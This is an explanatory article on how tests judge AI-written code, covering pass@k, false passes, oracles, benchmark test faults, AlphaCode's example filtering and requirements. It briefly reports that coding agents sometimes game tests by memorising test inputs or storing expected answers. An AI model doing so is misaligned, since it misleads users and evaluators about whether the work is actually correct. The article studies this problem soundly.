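# Who writes the tests for AI-generated code, and whether passing them counts as solving the problem

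## What does it mean for a program to pass its tests?

A software test runs a program on an input somebody chose and checks whether the result is right. Researchers use such tests to score AI systems that write code. They give a language model a description of a task, then run the program it writes against a set of tests. If the program passes every test, it counts as correct.

On HumanEval, a widely used benchmark, a solution is correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the benchmark as a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Its makers wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the code-sharing site, which already held solutions to many existing problems. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of how a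 prompt's format, persona and urgency affect the code, applies the same rule with hidden tests.

The usual score is pass@k, an estimate of the chance that at least one of k programs passes. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is about 0.92. Papers tend to describe c as the number of correct programs, but it is the number that pass, which can include incorrect programs and leave out correct ones.

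### One task and several programs

Suppose a programming task comes with one sentence, "return the median of a list", and two tests. The median is the middle number once the list is in order. The sentence is the specification, which states what the program must do, usually in ordinary language. The tests check that the list [1,2,3] gives 2 and the list [5] gives 5.

Each of these is a test case, which is an input and a way to judge whether the program's output for it is right. The way of judging is called the oracle, and here it is a stored answer that the computer compares with the output. Supplied tests, or visible tests, are those the system can see or run while it writes the program. Hidden tests are those the examiner keeps back and uses only to grade the finished program. HumanEval has both kinds. Its descriptions contain 2.7 example tests on average, according to *Towards Understanding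 the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024), and the model doesn't see the 7.7 graded tests, though some of them repeat the examples.

A program that returns the middle element without sorting the list gives 2 for [1,2,3] and 5 for [5], so it passes. But for [3,1,2] it gives 1, and the median is 2. A wrong program that passes every test is a false pass, which many papers call a false positive. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* gives a real example, a program written by the model GPT-3.5 that went wrong when its input x was 0. None of the HumanEval tests for that task set x to 0.

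Another program only checks whether the list is [1,2,3] or [5] and returns the stored answer. This is also a false pass, but nobody would write it by mistake, as they could the unsorted version. Test gaming means satisfying the tests without doing the task, for example by storing the expected answers or altering the tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that coding agents (language models that read and edit files, run commands and react to the results over many steps) sometimes produced programs that had memorised the test inputs.

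A hidden test on [3,1,2] would catch both programs. People who set exercises know the common mistakes and write tests for them. *Median solution in Creative category for Median*, posted by vvm70, includes the tests that the puzzle site CheckiO supplies with its median exercise. One is labelled "Not sorted list". Another, labelled "It's not an average", uses the list [1,300,2,200,1], whose median is 2 and whose mean is about 101.

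### When the test is at fault

Suppose a hidden test requires 1.5 for the list [1,2]. A program that returns the lower of the two middle numbers gives 1 and fails. It is hard to call that program wrong, because the specification has no rule for lists of even length. Averaging the two middle numbers is the common convention, but there are respectable alternatives. Python's *statistics* documentation describes median, which averages them, median_low, which returns the smaller, and median_high, which returns the larger. It suggests median_low when the answer should be a member of the data. A later version of the page also recommends median_low or median_high for data that can be ordered but not added. When a program meets the specification but fails a test, the result is a false rejection, which many papers call a false negative.

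Problem 47 in the HumanEval benchmark, in the copy on Hugging Face, has the description "Return median of elements in the list l". The description gives no rule for lists of even length, though one of the tests requires 5.5 for [6,5]. It does include an example with an even-length list, but the example is wrong. It gives 15.0 as the median of [-10,4,6,1000,10,20]. When the list is sorted, the two middle numbers are 6 and 10, which average to 8.0, and the test for that list requires 8.0. (15.0 is the average of 10 and 20, one place too far along.) A program that follows the example therefore fails, and a model passes by overriding part of what it was given. A good model will probably do so, since it has seen many medians in training. But then the pass depends on the model's knowledge of what people usually mean by "median" rather than on meeting the specification as written.

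Other benchmarks have similar faults. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which introduced a family of code-writing models, prints a test from the benchmark MBPP whose expected answer is wrong, so every correct program fails it. Sion and April gave a Claude model 20 tasks from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. It failed the hidden tests on one task, where the tests required a particular treatment of a negative number that the task description didn't specify. When a model this strong fails a test, the failure may be better evidence of a faulty test than of a faulty program.

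Some of this ambiguity is easy to remove by stating the rule in the problem. The median exercise on Invent with Python, a site for learners, states that an even-length list takes the average of the two middle numbers and that an empty list gives Python's "None" value. A test on [1,2] then has only one correct answer. But someone has to notice the question before they can write the rule, which is easy for medians and much harder for, say, a payment service.

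### Why more tests do not finish the job

Adding [3,1,2] to the tests rules out the unsorted program, and more tests rule out more wrong programs, but no finite number of tests rules out all of them. We can take a correct median program and add one line that makes it return 0 for a list that no test uses, such as [41,7,12]. The resulting program is wrong but passes every test. Returning 1 or 2 instead gives other wrong programs, and the same change can be made for infinitely many other untested lists.

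The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a hardware multiplier at his university that took two 27-bit numbers. There are 2 to the power 54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken over 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would ask for.

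Sion and April apply the same idea to coding agents. An agent that works until the visible tests pass may stop at any program that passes them, and far more programs pass the visible tests than meet the specification. They define an "evaluation gap" as the probability that a program passes the visible tests minus the probability that it passes the hidden ones. A positive gap means that success on the visible tests overstates correctness. The measure is limited because the hidden tests are also finite. If neither set includes an unsorted list, the careless median program passes both and the gap is zero. Sion and April also point out that hidden tests that go beyond the specification inflate the gap.

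Dijkstra's argument rules out certainty, but it doesn't imply that a passing program is probably wrong. How likely it is to be wrong depends on how it was produced. A program written without knowledge of the tests deserves more trust after passing than one that somebody adjusted until it passed. The kind of mistake also matters. The program that fails only on [41,7,12] is contrived, whereas ordinary mistakes tend to affect a whole class of inputs, which makes them easier to catch, provided that somebody thinks to test that class.

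For example, CraigWelch (2020) reported in *Error in median()* that the median function in the library of the programming language Euphoria returned the first element of any list with fewer than three elements. This is correct for a list of one, but the function gave 7 for [7,9] and 9 for [9,7]. Tests on longer lists would not have exposed the error, nor would a test on [7,9] alone if the tester took the lower middle number as the median.

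The number of tests is a poor guide to their strength. Invent with Python tells learners that their solution is correct if 1,004 checks hold. A thousand of these use random shuffles of the same nine numbers, which is an effective way to catch a program that forgets to sort, but the answer is always 6. A program can pass all 1,004 checks by looking only at the length of the list and returning 6 for nine numbers, 5.5 for ten, 2 for three and "None" for an empty list.

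A tester's knowledge can matter more than the number of tests. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (2024) describes a human expert strengthening the tests for HumanEval problems, including one that asks whether a number is prime. A fast method called the Fermat primality test gets nearly every number right but fails on rare exceptions such as 561. Random inputs would mostly miss these exceptions, but a tester who knows about them can quickly write a test that the method fails.

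The software writer Hillel Wayne lists some exceptions to Dijkstra's remark in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has few possible inputs, one can test them all. One can also prove that if a function is right for one member of a class of inputs, it is right for the rest, and then test one member of each class. The second method requires looking inside the program, as Dijkstra himself recommended. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra doubted that generating test cases automatically would help, because sampling would still miss whole classes of critical cases as long as the tester treated the program as a black box. Wayne also cautions that a proof shows that a program conforms to its specification, but the specification may itself be wrong or incomplete.

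### The oracle problem

Even if a computer could run the median program on every possible list, somebody would still have to know the right answer for each one. Telling correct behaviour from incorrect for a given input is called the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed work on it going back to 1978, when William Howden introduced the term "test oracle". The survey found that researchers had made much more progress on generating inputs automatically than on judging the outputs.

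Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right verdict but which nobody can have except in trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is truly right, and complete if it accepts everything that is truly right. For the list [3,1,2], an oracle that only checks whether the output is a member of the list is complete because it accepts 2. It is unsound because it also accepts 1, so the careless program would pass even though the tester had chosen an input that exposes its error. A false pass can therefore come from a missing input or from a weak oracle. An oracle that accepts only the stored answer 1.5 for [1,2] is sound but incomplete if the specification also permits 1, so it can reject a correct program. Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete.

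A computer can check a program's outputs against a formal specification, if one exists, or may be able to compare them with those of an earlier version. Crashes can be detected without a specification, since almost any crash is a fault. When these checks aren't enough, the last resort is a person, who may know the unwritten expectations and norms.

Benchmark makers often use a reference solution, a program accepted as correct, to check the tests or produce the expected answers. This makes it easy to add hundreds of tests, but the answers are only as good as the reference. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* found wrong reference solutions for 11 problems in HumanEval and for 4 in HumanEval+, the extended version with many more tests. A reference can also determine the expected answer where the specification leaves it open. For example, if a specification doesn't say how to find the median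 of an even number of values, a reference that averages the middle two makes 1.5 the expected answer for [1,2], even though nobody decided that it should be. Checking the test against the reference won't reveal this. Sion and April found the same problem in their own experiment, where some tests required a service to accept passwords made of unencodable characters because the reference happened to accept them, though the specification didn't say whether it should.

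In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner, a longtime teacher of the subject, calls oracles "heuristic devices," meaning that they are useful for making decisions but sometimes lead to the wrong one.

### Who writes the tests

The choice of inputs and oracle depends on what information the test writer had and what the tests were for. Six kinds of test writer matter for AI-generated code.

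| Author | What the author has to go on | What the tests are for |
|---|---|---|
| Contest setter | The exact problem, a reference solution and the usual mistakes of contestants | Separating right entries from wrong ones by one rule for everybody |
| Benchmark author | Short descriptions and reference solutions for many tasks | Comparing AI systems by a score that a computer can produce |
| Project developer | The existing code, its history and the change just made | Confirming the change and guarding it against later ones |
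| User | The need behind the request, much of it unwritten | Getting a program that serves that need |
| The model that wrote the code | The request, its own reading of it and its own code | Deciding when to repair the code and when to stop |
| Another model | The request, and the code if somebody provides it | Finding faults that the first model's tests miss |

A model can write tests competently when the specification is complete. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) has a model compute expected answers by running small pieces of code step by step instead of guessing. The worked example in its prompt is a median function whose description includes the averaging rule. For [1,3,2,5], the steps are to sort the list, check that its length is even, and average 2 and 3 to get 2.5. Without the averaging rule, the same procedure would still produce a number, but that number would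 depend on the model's guess about how to handle even-length lists.

The problem is worse when the program and the test share the same guess. A model that takes "median" to mean the element in the middle position will write a program that doesn't sort the list first, and may well add a test that [3,1,2] gives 1 instead of 2. The program then passes the test, though both are wrong. Sion and April call this a common-mode failure, in which two things made from one misreading fail on the same inputs. They add that a model that reads the specification correctly can still leave gaps in its tests, because it tests only the behaviour it had in mind when it wrote the code.

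Users are best placed to know what they want, but they seldom write it down as tests, and they may not realize there are choices to make. Someone who asks for the median number of children per family may not think about how to handle even-length lists until the program returns 1.5.

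## How did AlphaCode depend on the examples it was given?

Each problem in a programming contest comes with example tests, and a larger hidden set decides whether an entry counts as a solution. AlphaCode, a contest-programming system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used the examples to choose which of its programs to submit. In February 2022, the month DeepMind announced AlphaCode, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *A short comment on AlphaCode* that the system would be almost helpless without the examples.

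### From a million programs to ten

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) built the system by training a language model on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub, and then on about 13,000 old contest problems with people's right and wrong solutions. They tested it on problems from later contests on Codeforces, which holds weekly contests, so the training data could not have contained the answers.

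For each new problem, the model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To keep the programs from being too alike, the researchers varied the request by putting a random difficulty rating and random topic labels in front of the problem statement.

The system then ran every program on the examples and discarded those that gave a wrong output. This removed more than 99% of them. For the largest model, an average of 0.73% passed, but the share varied greatly between problems. The researchers used 117 validation problems while developing the system, and on about 8% of these, not one program in a million passed.

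Contests penalise wrong entries, so Li and colleagues allowed only ten submissions per problem. Thousands of programs could pass the example tests, and ten picked at random would include many that do the same thing. To avoid these duplicates, a second model generated new test inputs for the problem. The system ran up to 8,192 of the passing programs on 50 of these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. This order worked best, perhaps because correct programs tend to behave more alike than incorrect ones, which can fail in many ways.

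The second model wrote test inputs without expected outputs. Until AlphaCode submitted a program, it could check correctness only against the examples in the problem statement.

A problem counted as solved if any of the ten submitted programs passed all the hidden tests. AlphaCode solved 21.0% of the validation problems when it generated a thousand programs per problem, 26.2% with ten thousand, 31.8% with a hundred thousand and 34.2% with a million. On a separate set of 165 problems, it solved 29.6% with a hundred thousand. In simulated entries to ten Codeforces contests, it ranked on average in the top 54.3%, close to the median competitor, and needed 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved.

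### Davis's objection

Davis called AlphaCode an astonishing accomplishment and found nothing unfair in its method, but he saw a good deal of "monkeys typing Hamlet" in it. Although its programs were much better than random text, AlphaCode still had to generate a lot of them and needed the examples to find a correct one. Without examples, he wrote, human programmers could in most cases succeed "with a little more work", whereas AlphaCode would be "completely at a loss" and its success rate would drop by a factor of about 100. He also expected the number of programs it had to generate to grow exponentially with their length.

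Human contestants also run their programs on the examples, fix what fails and try again before they submit. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) describes the automated selection as a replacement for this trial and error. So the disagreement is about how well AlphaCode would perform without the examples, which can be partly worked out.

### Is a factor of 100 right?

Suppose that one program in 1,000 is correct and four in 1,000 are wrong but still pass the examples. Then five in 1,000 pass, and one in five of those is correct. If ten of those are picked independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one is correct about 89% of the time. Ten picks from the unfiltered programs would include a correct one only about 1% of the time, so in this case filtering with the examples makes success about 90 times as likely.

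More generally, let r be the share of programs that are right and w the share that are wrong but pass the examples. One random pick is right with probability r before filtering and r/(r + w) after it. Filtering therefore multiplies the chance of a right pick by 1/(r + w), or one divided by the share that pass. On average, 0.73% of AlphaCode's programs passed, which gives a factor of 137. Davis did not explain his figure, but it may come from a similar calculation.

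With ten picks the gain depends heavily on how hard the problem is. The table keeps w at four in 1,000 and changes r.

| Share of programs that are right | Ten picks, no filter | Ten picks after filtering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | nearly 100% | 1.5 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 89% | 90 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 2.5% | about 250 times |

The examples make little difference on an easy problem, because ten programs picked at random would probably include a correct one. On a very hard problem, the examples multiply the chance of success by 250, but AlphaCode still usually fails because far more wrong programs than right ones pass them.

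Real problems vary in the same way. Li and colleagues report that a small version of their model, with a billion parameters, got an easy validation problem called *Mocha and Math* right in 12% of its attempts, so ten random picks would solve it about 73% of the time. If the full system was at least as good at this problem, a hundredfold drop is too large for the validation set as a whole. AlphaCode solved about 40 of the 117 problems, so a hundredfold drop would leave an average of 0.4 solved, but *Mocha and Math* alone would contribute about 0.7. The drop could then be at most about 55-fold. That is still a large drop, and it is consistent with Li and colleagues' own comparison. When they picked ten programs without filtering, the solve rate stayed flat however many programs the model wrote, because ten random picks from a million are no better than ten from a thousand.

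The same paper gives figures for Codex, the OpenAI model whose makers wrote HumanEval, on an older set of problems called APPS. With one unfiltered program per problem, Codex solved 0.02% of the competition-level problems. When it wrote a thousand programs per problem and one was chosen from those that passed the examples, it solved 3.04%, about 150 times as many. On the introductory problems, the rate rose only 5.5 times, from 4.14% to 22.78%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the APPS tests accept many wrong programs, and a wrong program that passes the examples is more likely to pass weak tests too.

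The number of wrong programs that survive depends on the examples. One problem in the AlphaCode paper asks for YES or NO about each of four pairs of strings, so a program that guessed at random would pass one time in 16. Grouping the survivors helps. If all the wrong ones make the same mistake, and the generated inputs expose it, there are only two groups, so if the first submission is wrong, the second must be right. In practice the benefit was modest. With a million programs per problem, grouping raised the largest model's solve rate from 31.8% to 34.2%.

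### Selecting by examples is not test gaming

The tests that decided AlphaCode's score were hidden, so its use of the examples was not cheating. A program that stored the answers to the examples would have passed the filter but failed the hidden tests. For the problem with four pairs of strings, the hidden tests add over a hundred cases, including much longer strings. Li and colleagues had also generated extra tests for their own dataset, after finding that many wrong programs passed the tests in older datasets.

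The limit of ten submissions matters as much as the secrecy of the tests. A system that can submit as often as it likes can use the hidden tests to choose among its programs, so it hardly needs examples. Li and colleagues repeated their Codeforces evaluation twice without the limit. In one of these runs, AlphaCode solved an easy problem after 345 wrong submissions, which the contest rules allowed. Its average rank improved to the top 48.8%, but it used 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

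AlphaCode did have better examples than the human contestants in one respect. Some problems accept several correct answers but show only one in the example, so a filter that requires that answer rejects correct programs that give a different one. This is the incomplete oracle described earlier. The researchers replaced the example's answer with the one that most human solutions gave, and acknowledged that this was a slight advantage. The change affected about five of the problems that AlphaCode solved on Codeforces.

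### Removing the examples from the prompt

The examples were also part of the problem statement that the model received, so they could help it interpret the task before it wrote any code. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of the statement. They used the small model without retraining it, with 1,024 programs and ten submissions per problem.

AlphaCode depended less on the examples than on the other two parts of the problem statement. It solved 13.75% of the problems with the whole statement and 10.42% without the examples, a drop of about a quarter. The rate fell to 6.87% without the story that explains the task, and to 4.81% without the specification of the input and output.

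So the model wrote its programs mainly from the prose, and the system used the examples mainly to choose among those programs. This supports Davis's point about selection, but it also shows that the model was doing more than producing code at random until something matched. Other changes to the problem statement also suggest that the model relied on the prose. For a simplified problem that asked for the largest product of two neighbouring numbers, 17.1% of the small model's programs were right. When the researchers changed "maximum" to "minimum", 0.1% were.

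### Where 10 to the power 60 comes from

Davis's second point was that longer programs might require vastly more attempts. AlphaCode needed a million programs per problem to solve 34% of problems whose solutions were around 20 lines long. A 200-line program, which Davis gave as the length of a standard assignment in a second-year computer science class, might need 10^60. The calculation treats the long program as ten short ones that must all be correct, each with a one-in-a-million chance.

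Davis's figures amount to assuming that each line has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others, since two to the power 20 is about a million. If the chance is 90%, about one 200-line program in 1.4 billion is right. If it is 99%, about 13% of them are. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the program in every case, but a modest improvement in the model can reduce it from over a billion to about eight. Li and colleagues similarly observed that a better model could reach the same solve rate with exponentially fewer programs.

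The lines of a program aren't independent either, since a programmer who has found the right method will get most of them right together. The calculation also assumes that a program with one wrong line is worthless. AlphaCode did throw such programs away, but a system that can repair them doesn't have to get everything right at once. Davis cautioned that nobody could be sure of the exponential growth without testing it.

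In *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024) had GPT-4 write a program, run it on the examples and fix what failed, then do the same with six to eight more tests that the model had written itself. On AlphaCode's validation problems, the share solved within five attempts rose from 19% with a single prompt to 44%. The method beat AlphaCode with about a ten-thousandth as many model calls. But it relied no less on the examples, because some of the model's own tests were wrong. Every repair had to keep passing the supplied examples, which were the only tests the researchers knew to be correct.

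### What later systems no longer need

OpenAI's o1-ioi, a model trained further on programming problems for a 2024 contest, provides a fairly direct test of Davis's claim. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives its Codeforces rating with and without a filter that rejects programs failing the examples. Removing the filter would have ruined AlphaCode's performance, but it lowered o1-ioi's rating by only 285 points, from 2092 to 1807, which was still better than 93% of competitors. AlphaCode's estimated rating, with its filter, was 1238. However, o1-ioi could still read the examples and run its code on them while working, so this isn't a test without examples.

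Its successor o3 reached 2724 without a hand-built selection procedure. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs. Because the slow program generates expected outputs, o3 could check many more cases than the problem statement supplies. The comparison would not catch a misreading that both programs share.

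The same paper includes results on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 software projects, many involving several files, with no public tests for selecting among solutions. OpenAI's o1 completed 63.92% of the tasks at the first attempt. These tasks differ from contest problems and probably need less invention, but a system that depended completely on examples would have failed nearly all of them. The result is also evidence against the forecast about length, since o1 did not need an astronomical number of attempts to write code for a project.

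Contest systems still write many programs and choose among them. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading contest for school students, has six problems worth 600 points in total and allows up to 50 submissions per problem. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with a model anyone can download, by grouping programs by their behaviour much as AlphaCode did. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a much smaller model that passed the gold threshold of 438.3 points with at most 2,000 attempts and reached 507.66 with 5,000.

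The biggest change since AlphaCode is in the quality of a single attempt. Fewer than one in a hundred of AlphaCode's programs passed even the examples. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) scored several models on the 2025 olympiad using one program per problem and no selection. The best, GLM-5.2, earned 66% of the points, or about 396.

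Their own system, Ultra-CC, attempted the 2026 olympiad during the contest, with the same time and submission limits as the contestants. It scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human and a gold threshold of 361.12. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 programs per problem and submitted ten that differed from one another. In the last round, it wrote 1,000, ran them on model-generated inputs, and submitted the ten that a model-written script ranked highest. The procedure has no step that discards programs for failing the examples.

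Ultra-CC does use feedback that AlphaCode lacked. After each round, the official grader returned a score for every part of the problem, as it does for human contestants, and the model used these scores to write the next round of programs. When Ficek and colleagues ran a general version of the system on the 2025 problems, it scored 343.9 after one round and 502.0 after five. Some of that gain came from having 50 submissions instead of ten. Still, Ultra-CC's later programs depended on results from the contest setters' tests, which gave it more information than two or three printed examples could.

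The 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Japan for the world's best competitive programmers, also judged submissions during the contest, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026). OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

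Davis's claim that success depends completely on examples was nearly true for AlphaCode on all but the easier problems, but it is false for these later systems. o3 and Ultra-CC both had the examples in their prompts, so the contest results don't show how well they would do if the examples were also removed from the problem statement. Removing them would probably hurt models this strong only a little on a clearly written problem, but more on one where an example resolves an ambiguity in the text.

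In March 2022 Davis added that he suspected a different input layout might break AlphaCode. In every AlphaCode problem he had looked at, the first line of the input gave the number of cases and the cases followed. That layout is no longer essential, since Ultra-CC has solved olympiad problems in which the contestant writes a function and the grader calls it. But the contest setter still fixes the form of the input and output for those problems in advance and states it in full.

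## How does a contest problem differ from a request for working software?

The writer of a contest problem answers in advance nearly every question that a programmer at work would have to ask. Shore reprints a problem that AlphaCode solved in *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*. The program is given two strings, s and t, and must decide whether somebody typing s could end up with t by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. The problem statement explains what Backspace does when there is nothing to delete. It also specifies the layout of the input and limits each string to 100,000 lowercase letters and the total to 200,000. The program must print YES or NO for each pair, in capitals or lowercase. Four worked examples follow, with explanations.

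The size limits are part of the task. A program could try every choice of keys for a short string, but a string of 50 letters already allows over a quadrillion choices, so the contestant has to find a faster method.

### How setters write the tests

Contest setters write tests with particular wrong programs in mind. *A Proposal for a Task Preparation Process* (Diks, Kubica and colleagues, 2008) describes how the jury of the Polish Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, does this. One juror writes a model solution, several slower ones, and wrong ones that contestants are likely to submit, such as a program that overlooks some cases. The juror starts from scratch even if the problem's author has supplied a solution. A table then records which tests each program should pass. Most problems have 10 to 20 tests, plus about five simple ones that contestants can see.

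Before the contest, the jury writes a program to check the inputs and a second correct solution, independent of the first, to check the expected outputs. It also looks for border cases where the statement doesn't determine the answer. That check would have caught the missing rule for even-length lists in the median example. The jury does all this in advance because mistakes are usually found during the contest, when it is too late to correct them.

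*CodeContests+* (2025) defines three programs that problem setters on Codeforces write: a generator produces test inputs, a validator checks that each input obeys the limits in the problem statement, and a checker, which is the oracle, decides whether a contestant's output is right. When a problem has several right answers, the checker must do more than compare the output with a stored answer. Most setters use a site called Polygon. Its creator, MikeMirzayanov, added a warning that appears if no test reaches the smallest or largest value that the statement allows.

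izaron, in *How to prepare a programming contest*, who has set 15 to 20 problems, gives the example of a hard one with 100 tests. Between 5 and 15 people try each new problem without knowing the intended solution, and sometimes one of them gets a wrong program past all the tests. The setter can then strengthen them. Even so, izaron reckons that one problem in some dozens goes badly wrong, and weak tests are one of the usual reasons. Setters can live with that. A wrong reference solution is much worse, and Codeforces stops counting the contest towards ratings if one comes to light.

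Benchmark makers have started to copy these methods. For *AetherCode* (2025), 67 experts in competitive programming wrote tests aimed at wrong programs that the researchers had collected. Reviewers who had each won at least three gold medals at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for universities, then audited the tests. *AutoCode* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which a language model writes the checker. The model first writes 40 sample outputs and the correct verdict for each, then three candidate checkers, and the system keeps the checker that does best on the samples. However, if the model misreads the problem, that mistake could make both the samples and the checkers wrong.

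### Hacks

On Codeforces, contestants write tests too. A hack is an input that a contestant submits to try to break a rival's program that has passed the site's own tests. The contestant gains points if the hack succeeds and loses points if it fails.

*Codehacks*, by Hort and Moonen, contains 288,617 successful hacks (inputs that make a submitted program fail) for 5,578 problems. Contestants had made about a million attempts, and 393,382 (39%) succeeded. The dataset leaves out about 105,000 of the successful ones because Codeforces shortens very long inputs, so they can't be rerun. Roughly three quarters of the successful hacks made the program give a wrong answer, and most of the others made it run too long.

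Each of these hacks exposed a mistake in a program that had passed tests the setter wrote to catch mistakes. But the hacks' success rate is not the share of passing programs that are wrong, since contestants presumably attack the programs they suspect. Some hacks were also probably easy to find because there were few original tests, as Hort and Moonen point out.

*CodeHacker* (2026) automates the practice with a language model. Besides attacking the programs, the model attacks the checker by proposing a wrong output that the checker might accept. If the checker accepts it, the system uses the failure to improve the checker.

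### What a request leaves out

A request for software at work seldom gets the kind of preparation that a contest problem does. The people who want the software may disagree with one another, and they leave out what seems obvious to them and change their minds. Easterbrook (2004) observes in *What are requirements?* that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of new things for it to do.

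*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) offers a way to describe the gap between a need and a program, using the example of software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying, but the program can't detect anybody entering. It receives one signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can only lock or unlock the barrier.

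Some facts about the turnstile connect the two. A visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and the next visitor can't push until the first has gone in, so there are never more entries than pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier. The program can therefore give the customer what they want by keeping the barrier locked whenever there have been as many pushes as coins. Jackson and Zave call this rule the specification, a word they reserve for rules that mention only what the program can detect or control. They call what the customer wants the requirement. If the facts about the surroundings hold and the program meets the specification, the requirement is met.

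*Terminology*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, gives the definitions from Zave and Jackson's better-known 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. It uses "domain knowledge" or "domain assumptions" to mean facts about the program's surroundings that hold whatever the program does. Zave later wrote of requirements that the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

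Tests of a program can miss failures that happen outside it. A tester could send the turnstile program every short sequence of coins and pushes and find that it always locks at the right moment. But if two people squeeze through on one push, the zoo loses a fare even though the program is correct. Easterbrook gives a similar example of a door that unlocks when someone types a valid password. The software may work perfectly in an office but provide no security in a care home where residents share their passwords because they can't remember them.

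A requirement can also go unmentioned. A programmer might assume that someone must enter after each payment before anyone can pay again, which would satisfy the rule that nobody enters free. But a teacher with a class may want to insert all the coins first, and Jackson and Zave's customer wants to allow that. A programmer who didn't know about school groups would probably write the wrong program and the wrong test. Benchmarks that take their tasks from real projects can inherit unstated requirements like this.

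A contest problem has almost none of this. Nobody is typing the string s, and the requirement is just a relation between the input and output text. The assumptions about the input are true because the validator has checked them for every test. Easterbrook distinguishes verification, which checks a solution against the stated problem, from validation, which checks the stated problem against the real world. A contestant has to do only verification. Shore, a programmer, considers validation the core of the job. He thinks programmers mainly analyse what people want and express it clearly, and that the algorithms AlphaCode can write are a very small part of the work.

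### Tests as a way of saying what one wants

Tests can supply some of what a request leaves out. In test-driven development, programmers write a test first, then write code until the test passes. The test is a small piece of the specification that a computer can check. When a language model writes the code, somebody supplies the tests and the model fixes its program until they pass.

AlphaCodium, a method that tests and repairs generated programs, beat a single prompt when both used GPT-4. In 2025, Rosa and Gonzalez-Barahona repeated the experiment in *Evaluating Test-Driven Code Generation* with GPT-3.5 Turbo and two downloadable models, generating five programs for each of 261 contest problems, and got similar results. It's hard to tell how much the tests contributed, because the original method needed 15 to 20 model calls per program and the single prompt needed one. Some of the gain may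 have come from the extra attempts. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of calls.

People find it hard to think of enough tests in advance, so a system called TiCoder asks users to judge tests instead of writing them. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The request doesn't make clear whether "aa_bb_cc" should count.

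The model writes several programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user can approve the test, reject it or call it undefined, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer. If five programs out of ten pass, approving or rejecting the test eliminates five, whereas approving a test that nine pass eliminates only one. The process resembles AlphaCode's filter, except that the examples come from the model and a person has to confirm them.

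Fakhoury and colleagues tested whether reviewing tests helps people identify a correct program. Six of the 15 participants came from industry and nine from academia, though *Intent Formalization*, a 2026 paper on turning requests into checkable statements, describes them all as professional developers. Each participant did three tasks, each with a different version of the assistant. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five the researchers had prepared. They succeeded 40% of the time when they saw only the programs. When they first approved or rejected two proposed tests, they succeeded 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, the rate was 64%, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40%.

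One task shows why supplying outputs is harder. The task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer gave 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program. Recognising the right answer was easier than producing it, but Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have approved a test with 3 as the answer.

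The same paper reports a much larger experiment with four models on HumanEval and MBPP. With up to five questions per task, the pass rate rose by an average of 46 percentage points. The experiment used the reference solution instead of users to answer the questions, so the gain is best read as what TiCoder could achieve with a user who always answers correctly.

### Asking questions in words

A system can also ask the user to clarify a request. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes ClarifyGPT, a method that has a model write several programs for one request and treats differences in their behaviour as a sign that the request is ambiguous. Asking clarifying questions raised GPT-4's score on a cleaned-up version of MBPP from 71.0% to 80.8%.

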